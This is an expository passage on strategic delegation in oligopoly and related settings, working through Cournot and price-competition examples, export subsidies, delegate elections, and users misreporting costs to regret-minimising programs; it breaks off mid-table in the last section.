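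John Vickers opened *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985) with Schelling's remark about thugs. He argued that firms that try to maximise profit don't necessarily earn the most, and illustrated this with an entry game. In the version described earlier, an owner who ran the incumbent would share the market, so the other firm enters and the owner gets 1. A manager who cared enough about market share would fight entry, so the other firm stays out and the owner gets 2 without a fight.

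### A manager who acts as if costs were lower

The same idea applies to firms that are already in the market. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 per unit. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Economists call this Cournot competition.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, let each owner reward a manager for a mix of profit and sales revenue. Let α be the weight on profit and 1 − α the weight on sales. If *p* is the price and *q* is the firm's output, the manager maximises:

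α(*p* − 40)*q* + (1 − α)*pq* = (*p* − 40α)*q*

This is the profit of a firm with a unit cost of 40α, so a manager with a weight of 0.7 on profit acts as if each unit cost 28, although the owner still pays 40. Fanti, Gori and Sodini note in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* that Vickers's contract rewards units sold rather than revenue. The effect here is the same, since a manager who cares about profit plus a bonus of 12 per unit also acts as if each unit cost 28.

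Let *k*₁ and *k*₂ be the unit costs that the two managers act on. The first manager chooses *q*₁ to maximise (100 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *k*₁)*q*₁. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

*q*₁ = (100 − *k*₁ − *q*₂)/2

For each extra unit that the manager expects from the rival, the manager makes half a unit less. Outputs are therefore strategic substitutes, meaning that a more aggressive move by one side makes the other retreat. Solving this equation together with the second manager's gives:

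*q*₁ = (100 − 2*k*₁ + *k*₂)/3

*p* = (100 + *k*₁ + *k*₂)/3

If neither owner rewards sales, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 40. Each firm makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each owner earns 400.

Now suppose the first owner adds a small reward for sales that lowers *k*₁ to 37. The first manager makes 22 units. The second manager sees the new contract and cuts output to 19, so the price is 59 and the first owner earns 418. If the second manager had kept making 20 units, the first would have made 21.5, and the first owner's profit would have fallen to about 398. The first owner gains only because the second manager cuts output. Making slightly too much costs the first owner little, because profit was already at a peak, but the second manager's cut raises the price of every unit the first owner sells.

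### Why both owners do it

Each owner expects the managers to respond in this way and chooses a contract accordingly. The first owner's profit is the margin, *p* − 40, times output:

(*k*₁ + *k*₂ − 20)(100 − 2*k*₁ + *k*₂)/9

Setting the derivative with respect to *k*₁ to zero gives the owner's best choice:

*k*₁ = 35 − *k*₂/4

If the second owner doesn't reward sales, *k*₂ is 40 and the best *k*₁ is 25, which requires a weight of 62.5% on profit. The first firm then makes 30 units, the second makes 15, and the price is 55. The first owner earns 450 and the second earns 225. The outputs are the same as if the first firm could commit to a quantity before the second chose, which economists call Stackelberg leadership.

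If both owners reward sales, each chooses 28, because 35 − 28/4 = 28. Each manager makes 24 units, the price falls to 52 and each owner earns 12 × 24 = 288. In the table, "delegates" means that an owner rewards the manager for sales, and the first owner's profit is listed first.

| | Owner 2 delegates | Owner 2 doesn't delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 delegates | 288, 288 | 450, 225 |
| Owner 1 doesn't delegate | 225, 450 | 400, 400 |

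Delegating is dominant because it earns an owner 288 rather than 225 if the rival delegates, and 450 rather than 400 if the rival doesn't. But both owners would be better off if neither delegated. Fanti and colleagues describe delegation as the only subgame-perfect equilibrium and the owners' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Fershtman and Judd explain that each owner tries to lead the other's manager. When both do this, neither firm cuts output in response, and both produce more than they would without delegation.

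The table assumes that the owners first decide publicly whether to delegate and then choose the weights, so a lone delegator can choose 25 instead of 28. The dilemma would remain even if delegating always meant choosing 28. A lone delegator would then earn 448 and the other owner 256, so delegating would still be dominant. Fershtman and Judd's formulas imply that both owners lose 28% of their profit whenever demand is a straight line and the firms have the same constant unit cost.

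The loss is larger when measured against the best the owners could do together. If each firm made 15 units, the price would be 70 and each owner would earn 450, so welfare regret is 50 without delegation and 162 with it. The owners could reach 450 each through their managers' contracts, by penalising sales so that both managers acted as if cost were 55. But if one owner did this, the other would do best by having its manager act as if cost were about 21, so neither would keep to the arrangement.

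### No best weight, but only one equilibrium

Delegating is a dominant strategy in the table, but no single weight on sales is dominant. The best *k*₁ is 25 if the rival's manager acts on a cost of 40, but 30 if the rival's manager acts on a cost of 20. The more aggressive the rival's manager is, the less aggressive an owner wants their own manager to be. An owner therefore has to predict the rival's contract, which wasn't necessary when the only choice was whether to delegate.

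The equilibrium is still unique. In equilibrium, both *k*₁ = 35 − *k*₂/4 and *k*₂ = 35 − *k*₁/4 must hold, and the only solution is 28 for each. If an owner expects the rival to choose at random, the best response is still a single number, 35 minus a quarter of the rival's average choice, so neither owner randomises in equilibrium. If both owners started at 40 and kept responding to each other's last choice, they would move to 25, then 28.75, then about 27.8, cutting the distance from 28 by three quarters each time.

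Owners may not be free to choose any mix of profit and sales as a manager's goal. *When Sales Maximization is Profit-Maximizing* finds that an owner who can choose any mix never does best by putting all the weight on profit, but that pure sales maximisation may or may not raise profit. Brady (2025) studies a game in *Sales or Profits* in which each firm's manager must choose either sales or profit as the goal.

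In the example, a manager who maximised sales would ignore cost altogether. The firm would earn only 311 against a profit-maximising rival, less than the 400 it would earn by maximising profit, and two sales maximisers would each lose 222. If owners had to choose between the two pure goals, both would choose profit. But if the unit cost were 10, the payoffs would be different:

| | Rival maximises sales | Rival maximises profit |
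|---|---|---|
| Maximise sales | 778 | 978 |
| Maximise profit | 711 | 900 |

Telling the manager to maximise sales is now each owner's dominant strategy, and it leaves each owner with 778 when both could have had 900. Fershtman and Judd show that when owners can choose any mix of profit and sales, and costs are low enough, the equilibrium weight on profit is negative. At a cost of 10 per unit, the weight would be −0.8, so the managers would act as if each unit cost −8, and each owner would earn 648.

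### Who gains from the owners' loss?

Customers gain from the lower price. Their surplus is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, which for this demand line is half the square of total output. The table compares the outcomes with a price equal to cost, which gives the highest total of profit and customer surplus.

| | Price | Customers' surplus | Owners' combined profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
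| Neither owner delegates | 60 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| One delegates | 55 | 1,012.5 | 675 | 1,687.5 |
| Both delegate | 52 | 1,152 | 576 | 1,728 |
| Price equals cost | 40 | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |

When both owners delegate, customers gain 352 and the owners lose 224. The total rises by 128, which closes almost two thirds of the gap to the maximum possible total. In *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, Sklivas (1987) similarly concludes that firms with such managers behave more like perfectly competitive firms than the standard Cournot model predicts.

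The outcome is therefore Pareto-inefficient for the owners but better for society. If customers count too, it is Pareto-efficient among the outcomes that the owners' contracts could produce, because any rise in price would hurt customers and any fall would reduce the owners' combined profit. An agreement between owners to stop rewarding sales would act much like an agreement to raise prices.

### Unequal firms, and more of them

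The owners may not both lose if one firm has lower costs. Suppose the first firm's unit cost is 30 and the second's is 50. Fershtman and Judd's formulas then give these results:

| | Outputs | Price | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner delegates | 30, 10 | 60 | 900, 100 |
| Both delegate | 44, 4 | 52 | 968, 8 |

The low-cost owner gains 68 and the high-cost owner loses almost everything. The equilibrium is still inefficient for the owners, because both would earn more with outputs of 34 and 1, which would give them 1,190 and 15. But the low-cost owner would no longer agree to a simple ban on sales incentives. The low-cost firm's share of output rises from 75% to 92%, and Fershtman and Judd point out that this shift toward the lower-cost producer is a second source of efficiency.

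A monopolist wants a manager who maximises profit, because it has no rival to influence. Fershtman and Judd also prove that as the number of firms grows without limit, the owners' contracts approach pure profit maximisation. The distortion is therefore a feature of markets with a few firms. The table extends the original example, with a unit cost of 40 for every firm.

| Firms | Cost the managers act on | Profit per firm without delegation | Profit per firm with delegation |
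|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 28 | 400 | 288 |
| 3 | 28 | 225 | 108 |
| 5 | 31 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 35 | 30 | 4 |

As the number of firms rises above three, the incentives become less distorted, but each owner loses a larger share of profit. With *n* firms, the price exceeds cost by 60/(*n* + 1) without delegation and by only 60/(*n*² + 1) with it. With many firms, the margin without delegation is already so thin that even a small reward for sales removes most of it.

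### What the result depends on

Delegation has a strategic effect only if managers know each other's contracts, since they can't respond to incentives they don't know about. Fershtman and Judd argue that contracts change rarely, so managers would learn each other's incentives from experience, and that owners would want their own contracts to be known. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* objects that rivals can seldom rule out a hidden side agreement, and that the strategic effect disappears unless they can.

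The owners also have to stick to their contracts. If the rival's manager has settled on 24 units, an owner would do best to make 18 and earn 324 instead of 288. An owner who could secretly rewrite the contract at that point would tell the manager to maximise only profit. A rival who expected this would ignore the original contract.

Each manager's total pay is assumed to equal what they could earn elsewhere. An owner who adds a reward for sales can then cut the fixed salary by the reward's average value, so changing the manager's goal doesn't raise total pay. The profits above leave out this pay, which doesn't affect the owners' choices if each firm needs a manager anyway. It could affect them if owners could run their firms themselves and had to hire managers only to delegate. If a manager cost less than 50, delegating would still be dominant. Between 50 and 63, there would be two equilibria,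 one in which both owners hire managers and one in which neither does. Above 63, neither would hire one.

Fanti and colleagues model managers who bargain with owners over the reward for sales, instead of receiving a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The only equilibrium may then be for neither owner to delegate, depending on the managers' bargaining power and how similar the products are. The owners escape the dilemma because a manager with enough influence would make delegation too expensive.

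The equilibrium may also not be unique if other contracts are possible. Suppose owners could order their managers to make a fixed number of units. If one manager had to make 20, the rival couldn't influence that choice and would do best to make 20 too, so a profit of 400 each would be an equilibrium. The outcome with 288 each would also still be an equilibrium, because an owner facing a rival manager who acts as if each unit cost 28 can't do better than make 24 units. Fershtman and Judd accept that the owners would then probably settle on the better equilibrium.

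Fershtman and Judd defend the model by arguing that fixed orders work badly when owners don't know what demand will be. Suppose the 100 in the price formula will instead be 85 or 115, with equal probability, and the managers will find out which before they choose output. Against a rival committed to 20 units, an owner who also orders 20 earns 400 on average. A manager who maximises profit and can respond to demand earns the owner about 456. But once one manager can respond, the other owner gains by rewarding sales, so the better outcome is no longer an equilibrium. This supports the model but doesn't prove that the bad equilibrium is unique among all possible contracts. Fershtman and Judd call the restriction to linear mixes of profit and sales a major weakness.

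Owners reward revenue less when costs are uncertain. If each firm's cost is equally likely to be 30 or 50, independently of the other's, the equilibrium weight on profit rises from 70% to about 74%. A reward for revenue makes the manager ignore a fixed percentage of the cost, so it encourages extra output most when costs are high, which is when extra output is worth least to the owner.

This result requires the managers to choose their outputs at the same time. In *Reversing Roles*, Ludwick (1994) considers what happens if one manager chooses first and the other responds. The first manager already takes the rival's response into account, so only the second owner has a reason to distort the manager's incentives. In the example, the second manager would act as if cost were 20. The first firm would make 20 units and earn 200, and the second would make 30 units and earn 300. Without sales incentives,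 the first firm would have earned 450 and the second 225, so delegation reverses the usual advantage of moving first.

Finally, the firms must compete in quantities for delegation to lower both owners' profits. If they instead compete on price and sell similar but not identical products, a firm that charges more encourages its rival to do the same. Owners therefore discourage aggressive selling, and both can earn more by delegating.

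## When does the same delegation raise profits instead?

Rewarding managers for sales hurts both owners in the Cournot model because a manager who expects a rival to produce more produces less. When firms set prices instead, a firm that expects its rival to charge more can usually charge more too, as with two cafés on the same street. Prices are then strategic complements, meaning that a more aggressive move by one firm, such as a price cut, makes the other more aggressive, and a gentler move makes it gentler. An owner who wants a rival to raise its price therefore needs a manager who charges more than a profit-maximiser would.

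### Owners who penalise sales

Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products at a unit cost of 20. The first firm's sales depend on both prices:

*q*₁ = 60 − *p*₁ + *p*₂/2

The second firm's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. Fershtman and Judd let each owner pay the manager for a mix of profit and sales, as in the quantity model, so each manager again acts as if the unit cost were some number *k*. The first manager does best by charging:

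*p*₁ = 30 + *k*₁/2 + *p*₂/4

If neither owner distorts the manager's incentives, *k* is 20 for both, each firm charges about 53.3 and each owner earns 1,111. Suppose the first owner puts a weight of 1.22 on profit and −0.22 on sales. The first manager then acts as if each unit cost about 24.5 and charges 55.7. The second manager responds with a smaller increase, to 53.9. The first owner earns 1,116, and the second owner, who changed nothing, earns 1,151. If the second manager hadn't raised the price, the first owner's profit would have fallen to about 1,106.

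| | Owner 2 delegates | Owner 2 doesn't delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 delegates | 1,157, 1,157 | 1,116, 1,151 |
| Owner 1 doesn't delegate | 1,151, 1,116 | 1,111, 1,111 |

Delegating is again each owner's dominant strategy, but now both owners are better off when both delegate. The equilibrium contracts are also unique. The first owner's best choice is *k*₁ = 24.1 + *k*₂/56, so an owner hardly needs to predict the rival's contract, and both choose about 24.5.

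Fershtman and Judd point out that the difference in outcome comes from how the firms compete, not from how their products differ. If the same two firms chose quantities instead, each owner would earn 1,200 without delegation, and a lone delegator would gain 5 and reduce the rival's profit by 42. When the firms choose prices, a lone delegator also gains 5, but the rival gains 40. The private gain from delegating is almost the same in both cases, so whether it leads to a dilemma depends on how each owner's choice affects the other.

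The owners would together do best if both firms charged 70, which would earn each owner 1,250. Welfare regret is therefore 139 without delegation and 93 with it. The unique equilibrium is still Pareto-inefficient for the owners, but delegation has reduced the loss instead of causing it.

The owners' combined gain of 92 comes at the expense of customers. Consumer surplus falls by more than twice as much, from 2,222 to 2,025. Sklivas likewise finds that delegation makes price-setting firms behave more like colluding ones.

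Fershtman and Judd also consider the prediction more secure when firms compete on price than when they compete on quantity. In the quantity model, owners who knew what demand would be could order their managers to produce fixed quantities and reach a better equilibrium. In the price model, owners could restore the no-delegation outcome by ordering managers to charge fixed prices, but both owners would earn less, so they have no reason to settle on it.

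### Paying managers for the rival's profit

Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, study a different contract, in which the manager maximises the firm's own profit plus a weight times the rival's profit. The owner chooses the weight, which can be negative. With linear demand and constant unit costs, prices and outputs are then the same whether the firms choose prices or quantities. The table applies both kinds of contract to the same market.

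| | Firms choose prices | Firms choose quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Neither owner delegates | 1,111 each | 1,200 each |
| Both use profit and sales | 1,157 each | 1,163 each |
| Both use relative profit | 1,172 each | 1,172 each |

When the firms choose prices, each owner gives the rival's profit a weight of 1/3, which makes the manager reluctant to undercut. When they choose quantities, the weight is −1/5, which makes the manager more eager to increase output. Both firms' prices end up at 57.5 in either case.

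A price-setting manager with a weight of 1/3 responds to the rival's price by the rule *p*₁ = 38.3 + *p*₂/3. A quantity-setting manager with a weight of −1/5 responds to the rival's output by the rule *q*₁ = 37.5 − *q*₂/5. Any pair of prices that satisfies the first rule produces outputs that satisfy the second. An owner cares only about the resulting prices and outputs, and picks the best combination that the rival manager's rule allows. Since both rules allow the same combinations, the owners reach the same prices and outputs whether their managers set prices or quantities.

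A contract based on profit and sales can't achieve this, because it shifts a manager's whole response up or down without changing how strongly the manager reacts to the rival. Bhattacharjee and Pal (2013), in *Price vs. Quantity in duopoly with strategic delegation*, find that the equivalence also fails when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it.

Miller and Pazgal's result also covers markets where one firm sets a price and the other a quantity. The right incentive for a manager depends on what the *rival* sets. An owner facing a quantity-setter wants an aggressive manager, who will make the rival cut output, while an owner facing a price-setter wants a gentle one.

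The equilibrium is unique only because the contract has a single adjustable weight. Miller and Pazgal show that if owners can separately control how much a manager produces and how strongly the manager reacts to the rival, any combination of positive prices and outputs that fits demand can be an equilibrium. In the example, both firms could charge 65 and earn about 1,238 each, but prices barely above cost could also be an equilibrium. To sustain the price of 65, each manager would have to produce almost half a unit more for every extra unit the rival produced, so that neither owner would gain by expanding.

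### When one firm is much stronger

When firms choose quantities, delegation can help the low-cost owner if the cost gap is large enough, as it did when the firms' unit costs were 30 and 50. Take the original Cournot market, where the price is 100 minus total output, and suppose one firm's unit cost stays at 40 while the other's is higher. In *Strategic Delegation under Cost Asymmetry*, Delbono, Lambertini and Marattin (2015) prove that both owners delegate in the only equilibrium and that both lose by it when the cost gap is small. Their proof covers costs of up to 47.5 for the high-cost firm, but their formulas imply that both owners lose until that cost reaches about 53. Between 53 and 60, the low-cost owner gains. Above 60, the high-cost firm would sell nothing once both owners delegated.

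At a cost of 55, for example, delegation raises the low-cost owner's profit from 625 to 648 and cuts the rival owner's from 100 to 18. The low-cost firm's margin falls from 25 to 18 per unit, but it sells 36 units instead of 25, while its rival sells 6 instead of 10.

This exception is much narrower if each firm's unit costs rise with output, because rising costs limit how far the stronger firm can profitably expand. In *A note on managerial delegation with asymmetric and convex costs* (2015), each extra unit costs a firm 2 more than the one before. If the weaker firm's first unit costs 66, the stronger firm's must cost less than about 10 for its owner to gain from delegation. If costs were constant, a cost below about 57 would be enough.

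A large quality gap between the firms can have the same effect. Colombo (2022), in *Prisoner dilemma in a vertical duopoly with managerial delegation*, finds that both owners still delegate, but the owner of the high-quality firm earns more than they would without delegation if the gap is large enough. The reason is probably similar, in that a firm whose product customers value more can profit from extra sales even at a lower price.

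Inequality between the firms also matters when owners have to pay to hire a manager. Basu (1995), in *Stackelberg equilibrium in oligopoly*, shows that only one owner may then delegate, even if a manager costs both owners the same. Suppose a manager costs 20 and the firms' unit costs are 40 and 55. Before the manager's pay, hiring one raises the low-cost owner's profit by at least 78, whatever the other owner does, but the other owner would then gain less than 4 by also hiring one. In the only equilibrium, therefore, only the low-cost owner hires a manager. That owner earns 683 after paying the manager, up from 625 if neither hired one, while the other owner's profit falls from 100 to 14.

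### Changing what owners can reward

Paying managers for market share or relative profit doesn't remove the dilemma when similar firms choose quantities, according to the literature reviewed in *Managerial delegation theory revisited* (Fanti, Gori and Sodini). Both kinds of pay give a manager a reason to take sales from the rival, so output rises much as it does with a sales bonus. Ritz (2005) notes in *Strategic incentives for market share* that market-share goals are prominent in many industries, especially where managers follow league tables.

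Relative-profit pay reduces the loss. In the original Cournot market, where both unit costs are 40, each owner gives the rival's profit a weight of −1/3 and earns 337.5, compared with 288 under sales contracts and 400 without delegation. When the rival adds one unit of output, a manager paid this way cuts output by a third of a unit rather than half, so each owner has less to gain from trying to make the rival produce less.

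Fanti, Gori and Sodini cite research in which owners choose among these kinds of pay and relative profit is the dominant choice. In their own model, this ranking, too, can change if managers bargain over their contracts.

Restricting owners to extreme contracts can change the equilibrium more than switching to a different kind of bonus. Suppose both firms' unit costs are 30 and each owner must tell the manager to maximise either profit or revenue:

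| | Rival maximises revenue | Rival maximises profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise revenue | 111 | 578 |
| Maximise profit | 178 | 544 |

Each owner now wants to do the opposite of what the rival does, so there are two pure equilibria, and in each only one manager maximises revenue. Delbono and colleagues were responding to a model of this kind by Sen and Stamatopoulos, in which the firms had unequal costs and the less efficient one could earn more. Delbono and colleagues show that the result depends on owners having an all-or-nothing choice between profit and revenue. In the table's market, the dilemma returns if owners can choose any mix of the two. Each manager then acts as if the unit cost were 16, and each owner earns 392 instead of the 544 they would earn without delegation.

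### When customers or governments react

A public contract can also influence people outside the two firms. Some products, such as messaging services, become more valuable to each customer as more people use them, an effect economists call a network externality. Bhattacharjee and Pal (2014), in *Network Externalities and Strategic Managerial Delegation in Cournot Duopoly*, find that delegation raises both owners' profits if this effect is strong, but that the dilemma remains if it is weak.

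Suppose, as an invented example, that the price customers will pay in the original Cournot market rises by 0.9 for each unit they expect the two firms to sell in total. Customers see the managers' contracts before forming their expectations, which turn out to be correct. A manager who maximises profit takes these expectations as given and restricts output to keep the price up. Without delegation, each firm makes 50 units, the price is 90 and each owner earns 2,500. Both owners would prefer much higher output, because customers who expected a larger network would pay more at any given output. At 150 units each, the price would be 70 and each owner would earn 4,500.

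A reward for sales convinces customers that output will be high. When both owners offer one, each firm makes about 206 units, the price is about 59 and each owner earns about 3,870. The firms produce more than is best for the owners, because each owner is still trying to make the other firm produce less, but both owners earn much more than they would without delegation. If customers would pay only 0.5 more for each expected unit, delegation would lower each owner's profit from 900 to 675. Delegation raises profits once that amount exceeds about 0.79. The same paper finds that delegation benefits customers and society as a whole whether the network effect is weak or strong.

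A government may also react to contracts. Buccella, Fanti and Gori (2020), in *“Green” managerial delegation theory*, model two firms that pollute, pay a tax on their emissions and can spend money to reduce them. Owners can hire managers and base their pay on both profit and the emissions that remain after this clean-up. Although the contract is called "green", in equilibrium it rewards those emissions, so at a given tax rate the managers produce more and clean up less.

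The result depends on how much weight the government gives to environmental damage. When the weight is between about 0.40 and 0.77, there are two equilibria, one in which both owners delegate and a better one in which neither does. Above 0.77, delegating is dominant and both owners lose. At a weight of 0.5, the best tax for society, as a share of the highest price any customer would pay, is about 5% if neither owner delegates, 9% if one does and 12% if both do. The higher tax eliminates what a lone delegator would otherwise gain.

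This escape works only if the tax responds to the contracts. Buccella and colleagues describe the government as moving first, but they compare profits at the tax that would suit each combination of contracts. If the tax rate is the same for every combination, then under their profit formulas delegating is the dominant strategy and both owners end up worse off, as in the standard model.

With ordinary sales contracts and identical products, they find a dilemma at every damage weight they consider. But if the products differ enough, the only equilibrium is for neither owner to delegate. The owners then have little to gain from influencing each other, so the higher tax probably outweighs that gain.

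### Predicting a dilemma from the contracts

In Miller and Pazgal's model, two firms under relative-profit contracts charge 57.5 and earn 1,172 each, whether they compete on price or quantity. Compared with no delegation, each firm earns 61 more if they compete on price and 28 less if they compete on quantity, so the price alone doesn't show whether delegation has helped the owners.

The contracts can suggest whether delegation raises profits. Owners who penalise sales are probably trying to soften price competition, and owners who reward sales are probably trying to make a rival cut output. But owners also reward sales in markets with strong network effects, and there both owners gain. In markets where only some firms have managers, *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly* finds that how profitable it is to have one depends critically on whether firms choose prices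 or quantities and on how many firms have managers and how many don't.

Predicting whether delegation raises or lowers profits therefore requires showing that each owner has a reason to delegate and estimating what each would earn if nobody delegated. That estimate requires knowing how rivals, customers and any regulator would respond.

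## Where else do principals gain by giving agents goals that are not their own?

A government that subsidises an exporter changes the exporter's goals, much as an owner changes a manager's goals by rewarding sales. Voters can do something similar by electing a negotiator who disagrees with them, and people can do it by misreporting their preferences to a program that acts for them. In each case the principal hopes to gain from how the other side's agent responds.

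### Governments that subsidise exporters

Export subsidies make little sense in a perfectly competitive market because they lower the price a country gets for its goods. In *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, Brander and Spencer (1984) explain why a government might still want them in an industry with few firms and large profits. In their model, two countries have one firm each, and both firms sell only in a third country. Each government announces a subsidy per unit, and then the firms choose how much to produce.

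Suppose the price is again 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40. A firm with a subsidy of *s* acts as if its unit cost were 40 − *s*. The government cares about the firm's profit minus what taxpayers pay:

(*p* − 40 + *s*)*q* − *sq* = (*p* − 40)*q*

This is also what an owner earns when a manager acts as if each unit cost 40 − *s*, so the two games have the same solution. Owners wanted managers who acted on a cost of 28, so governments choose a subsidy of 12. The table shows the results for one country.

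| | Subsidy per unit | Firm's profit | Cost to taxpayers | Country's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country subsidises | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Only this country subsidises | 15 | 900 | 450 | 450 |
| Only the other country subsidises | 0 | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| Both subsidise | 12 | 576 | 288 | 288 |

Subsidising is each government's dominant strategy, and in the only equilibrium both countries get 288 instead of the 400 they would get under free trade. Brander (1995), in *Strategic Trade Policy*, calls this a prisoner's dilemma. But each firm earns 576 instead of 400, and customers in the third country pay 52 instead of 60. The firms therefore have a reason to lobby for subsidies that make both exporting countries poorer.

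Some evidence suggests that subsidies help such firms. In November 1997, news reports implied that the World Trade Organization might force the United States to end an export subsidy. Desai and Hines (2004), in *Market Reactions to Export Subsidies*, found that American exporters' share prices fell sharply, especially if the subsidy was very valuable to them, and that the share prices of exporters with high profit margins also fell markedly. This fits the model's prediction about firms, but share prices don't show whether the country gained from the subsidy.

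Together, the two exporting countries would do best by taxing exports at 15 per unit, which would give them 450 each. Brander and Spencer point out that each would have an incentive to cheat on any agreement to stop subsidising, so international rules against subsidies are likely to need regular reinforcement.

The importing country can also set a tariff. If it does so at the same time as the exporting countries choose subsidies, Brander and Spencer's formulas give a tariff of about 17 and subsidies of about 8.6. Each exporting country gets 147, compared with 225 if neither subsidised and the importer set its best tariff of 15. The subsidies raise the importer's tariff revenue by 30%.

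### When a subsidy isn't worth paying

The model assumes that a dollar of subsidy costs the country only a dollar, but the taxes that fund it also distort the economy. Brander cites estimates that raising a dollar in taxes costs between $1.17 and $1.56. In the example, a cost of $1.20 per dollar raised would cut the equilibrium subsidy from 12 to about 3.5, and at any cost above $1.33 the governments would rather tax exports than subsidise them.

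A subsidy is also less attractive to a country with several exporters, because they compete with each other. If one country had two firms and the other had one, the two firms would together produce 30 units without a subsidy, which is exactly the amount their government would want if the other country didn't subsidise. With three firms, the government would want to restrict exports.

If firms compete on price, governments should tax exports even if raising money costs nothing extra. In the price-setting market above, each government would charge a tax of about 4.5 per unit, and both countries would gain, just as both owners gained by penalising sales. If the same firms competed on quantity, each government would pay a subsidy of about 5.3 per unit, and both countries would lose. To choose between a tax and a subsidy, a government therefore needs to know how firms compete, which Bian, Head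 and Orr observe is not obvious for a given industry.

This problem may be less serious if the firms' owners also set their managers' incentives. In *Strategic Trade and Delegated Competition*, Miller and Pazgal (2003) let owners see the subsidies and then reward managers for relative profit. In the same market, each government would then pay a subsidy of about 1.8 whether the firms competed on price or quantity. Owners can make their own managers as aggressive or gentle as they want, but a subsidy still helps a country because it changes the contract that the rival owner chooses. The governments still face a dilemma because each country gets 1,157 with the subsidies and 1,172 without them.

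Fanti and Buccella (2017), in *Firms controlled by owners and managerial firms*, study the case where only one firm has a manager. In the original market, where each unit costs 40, rewarding the manager for sales already does what a subsidy would do, so that firm's government does best not to intervene. The other government pays a subsidy of 20, which raises its country's gain from 225 to 300 and cuts the first country's from 450 to 200. Only one country loses, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If the manager has enough bargaining power to demand a larger sales bonus, the firm produces too much and its government taxes it to reduce output. Fanti and Buccella find that both countries can then be better off than under free trade, depending on the manager's power and how similar the products are.

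### Voters who elect someone unlike themselves

Voters may also gain by choosing a representative who disagrees with them. Björn Segendorff showed in 1998 that a country negotiating over a shared public good can benefit from sending a delegate who values the good less than the country does. Such a delegate is harder to satisfy, so the other side has to pay a larger share of the cost.

Suppose two countries send delegates to negotiate how much flood protection to build along a shared river. Building *g* units costs *g*²/2, and the majority in each country values each unit at 10. The delegates choose the amount that maximises their combined gain according to their own values, and divide the cost so that they gain equally. If talks fail, neither country builds anything. Delegates who share the majorities' values agree on 20 units, and each country gains 100.

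If the delegates instead value each unit at *v*₁ and *v*₂, they build *v*₁ + *v*₂ units. The first country's majority gains:

(10 − *v*₁)(*v*₁ + *v*₂) + (*v*₁ + *v*₂)²/4

This is highest when *v*₁ = (20 − *v*₂)/3. If the other country's delegate values each unit at 10, the majority would choose a delegate who values it at about 3.3. Its gain would rise to 133, and the other country's would fall to 44. But both majorities have the same incentive, and in the only equilibrium both delegates value each unit at 5. The countries then build 10 units instead of 20, and each gains 75 instead of 100.

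The equilibrium is unique because the delegates can adjust how much they build. Suppose they instead negotiate over a single project that costs 12 and is worth 10 to each country. Many pairs of delegates would then be equilibria. In one, each delegate values the project at 6, and they would still build it, so neither country would lose by delegating. In others, both countries would send delegates who value the project so little that they reject it.

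Voters may prefer a delegate who values public spending more than they do if a fixed rule divides the bill. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate studied this in 2003 for legislatures that pay for local projects from common taxes. Suppose two districts each have a local project. Providing *g* units of a project costs *g*²/2, and each district pays half of the total bill. Each unit is worth 10 to the district that gets it and nothing to the other. The representatives choose the number of units for each district that maximises their combined gain. If they share their voters' values, each district gets 10 units and gains 50.

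However, voters pay only half the cost of their own project, so they do best to elect someone who values each unit at 20, whatever the other district does. Each district then gets 20 units, which are worth 200 to it, but its share of the total cost is also 200, so it gains nothing. If both districts benefited equally from every project, voters would have no reason to elect someone whose values differ from their own.

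In 2018, Wolfgang Habla and Ralph Winkler found a related problem in markets for pollution permits. When countries link their permit markets, voters or governments may gain by appointing someone who cares less about pollution than they do. If the markets stay separate, voters or governments do best to appoint someone who shares their views.

Suppose the first unit of emissions is worth 20 to each country's firms and each further unit is worth 1 less. Each unit emitted in either country harms each country by 6. With separate markets, each country issues 14 permits and gets a net benefit of 14. Neither country's choice affects the other's, so a delegate with different views wouldn't help. When the markets are linked, extra permits from one country lower the common price, and the other country responds by issuing fewer. Each country therefore wants a delegate who acts as if the harm were only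 4. In the only equilibrium, each country issues 16 permits and its net benefit falls to zero.

Delegation can also help both sides. In Persson and Tabellini's *The Politics of 1992* (1992), two elected governments tax capital that can move between their countries. When capital moves more easily, the governments compete by cutting taxes, but voters also respond by electing different governments, which partly offsets this competition.

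For example, suppose the amount of capital in a country is 60 minus its own tax rate, plus half the other country's rate, and the majority in each country wants as much revenue as possible. Governments that share this goal set a rate of 40 and each raise 1,600. A majority can do better by electing a government that is keener on high taxes than it is, because the other government will then raise its rate too. When both majorities do this, the rates rise to about 43.6 and each country raises 1,666. Each could raise a maximum of 1,800 if both set a rate of 60, so delegation recovers only part of the loss.

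| What the delegates decide | How the delegate differs from the majority | Each side's payoff without and with distorted delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A shared public good | Values it less | 100, 75 |
| Local projects with a shared bill | Values them more | 50, 0 |
| Permits in a linked market | Cares less about pollution | 14, 0 |
| Taxes on mobile capital | Prefers higher taxes | 1,600, 1,666 |

### Users who misreport their goals to a program

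Many advertisers bid through programs that learn from experience. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, ask whether people should tell such programs the truth. Each user reports some private information, such as a production cost, and the programs then play the same game over and over. The programs minimise regret, meaning that over time each does almost as well as it would have done with the best single move against what the others actually did. (This regret is a measure of how well a program learns, and differs from the principals' welfare regret.)

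The users are therefore playing a game of their own, in which a strategy is a report and the payoff is the average result according to the user's true preferences. Each program does its best for its user given how the others play, but it doesn't try to influence how they play. Because the others respond to what the program does, a user can influence them by misreporting, so honesty may not be the user's best strategy.

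Kolumbus and Nisan use a Cournot market in which the price is 1 minus total output and each firm's true unit cost is 1/2. Regret-minimising programs approach the only equilibrium of the game defined by the reported costs.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Users' true profits |
|---|---|---|
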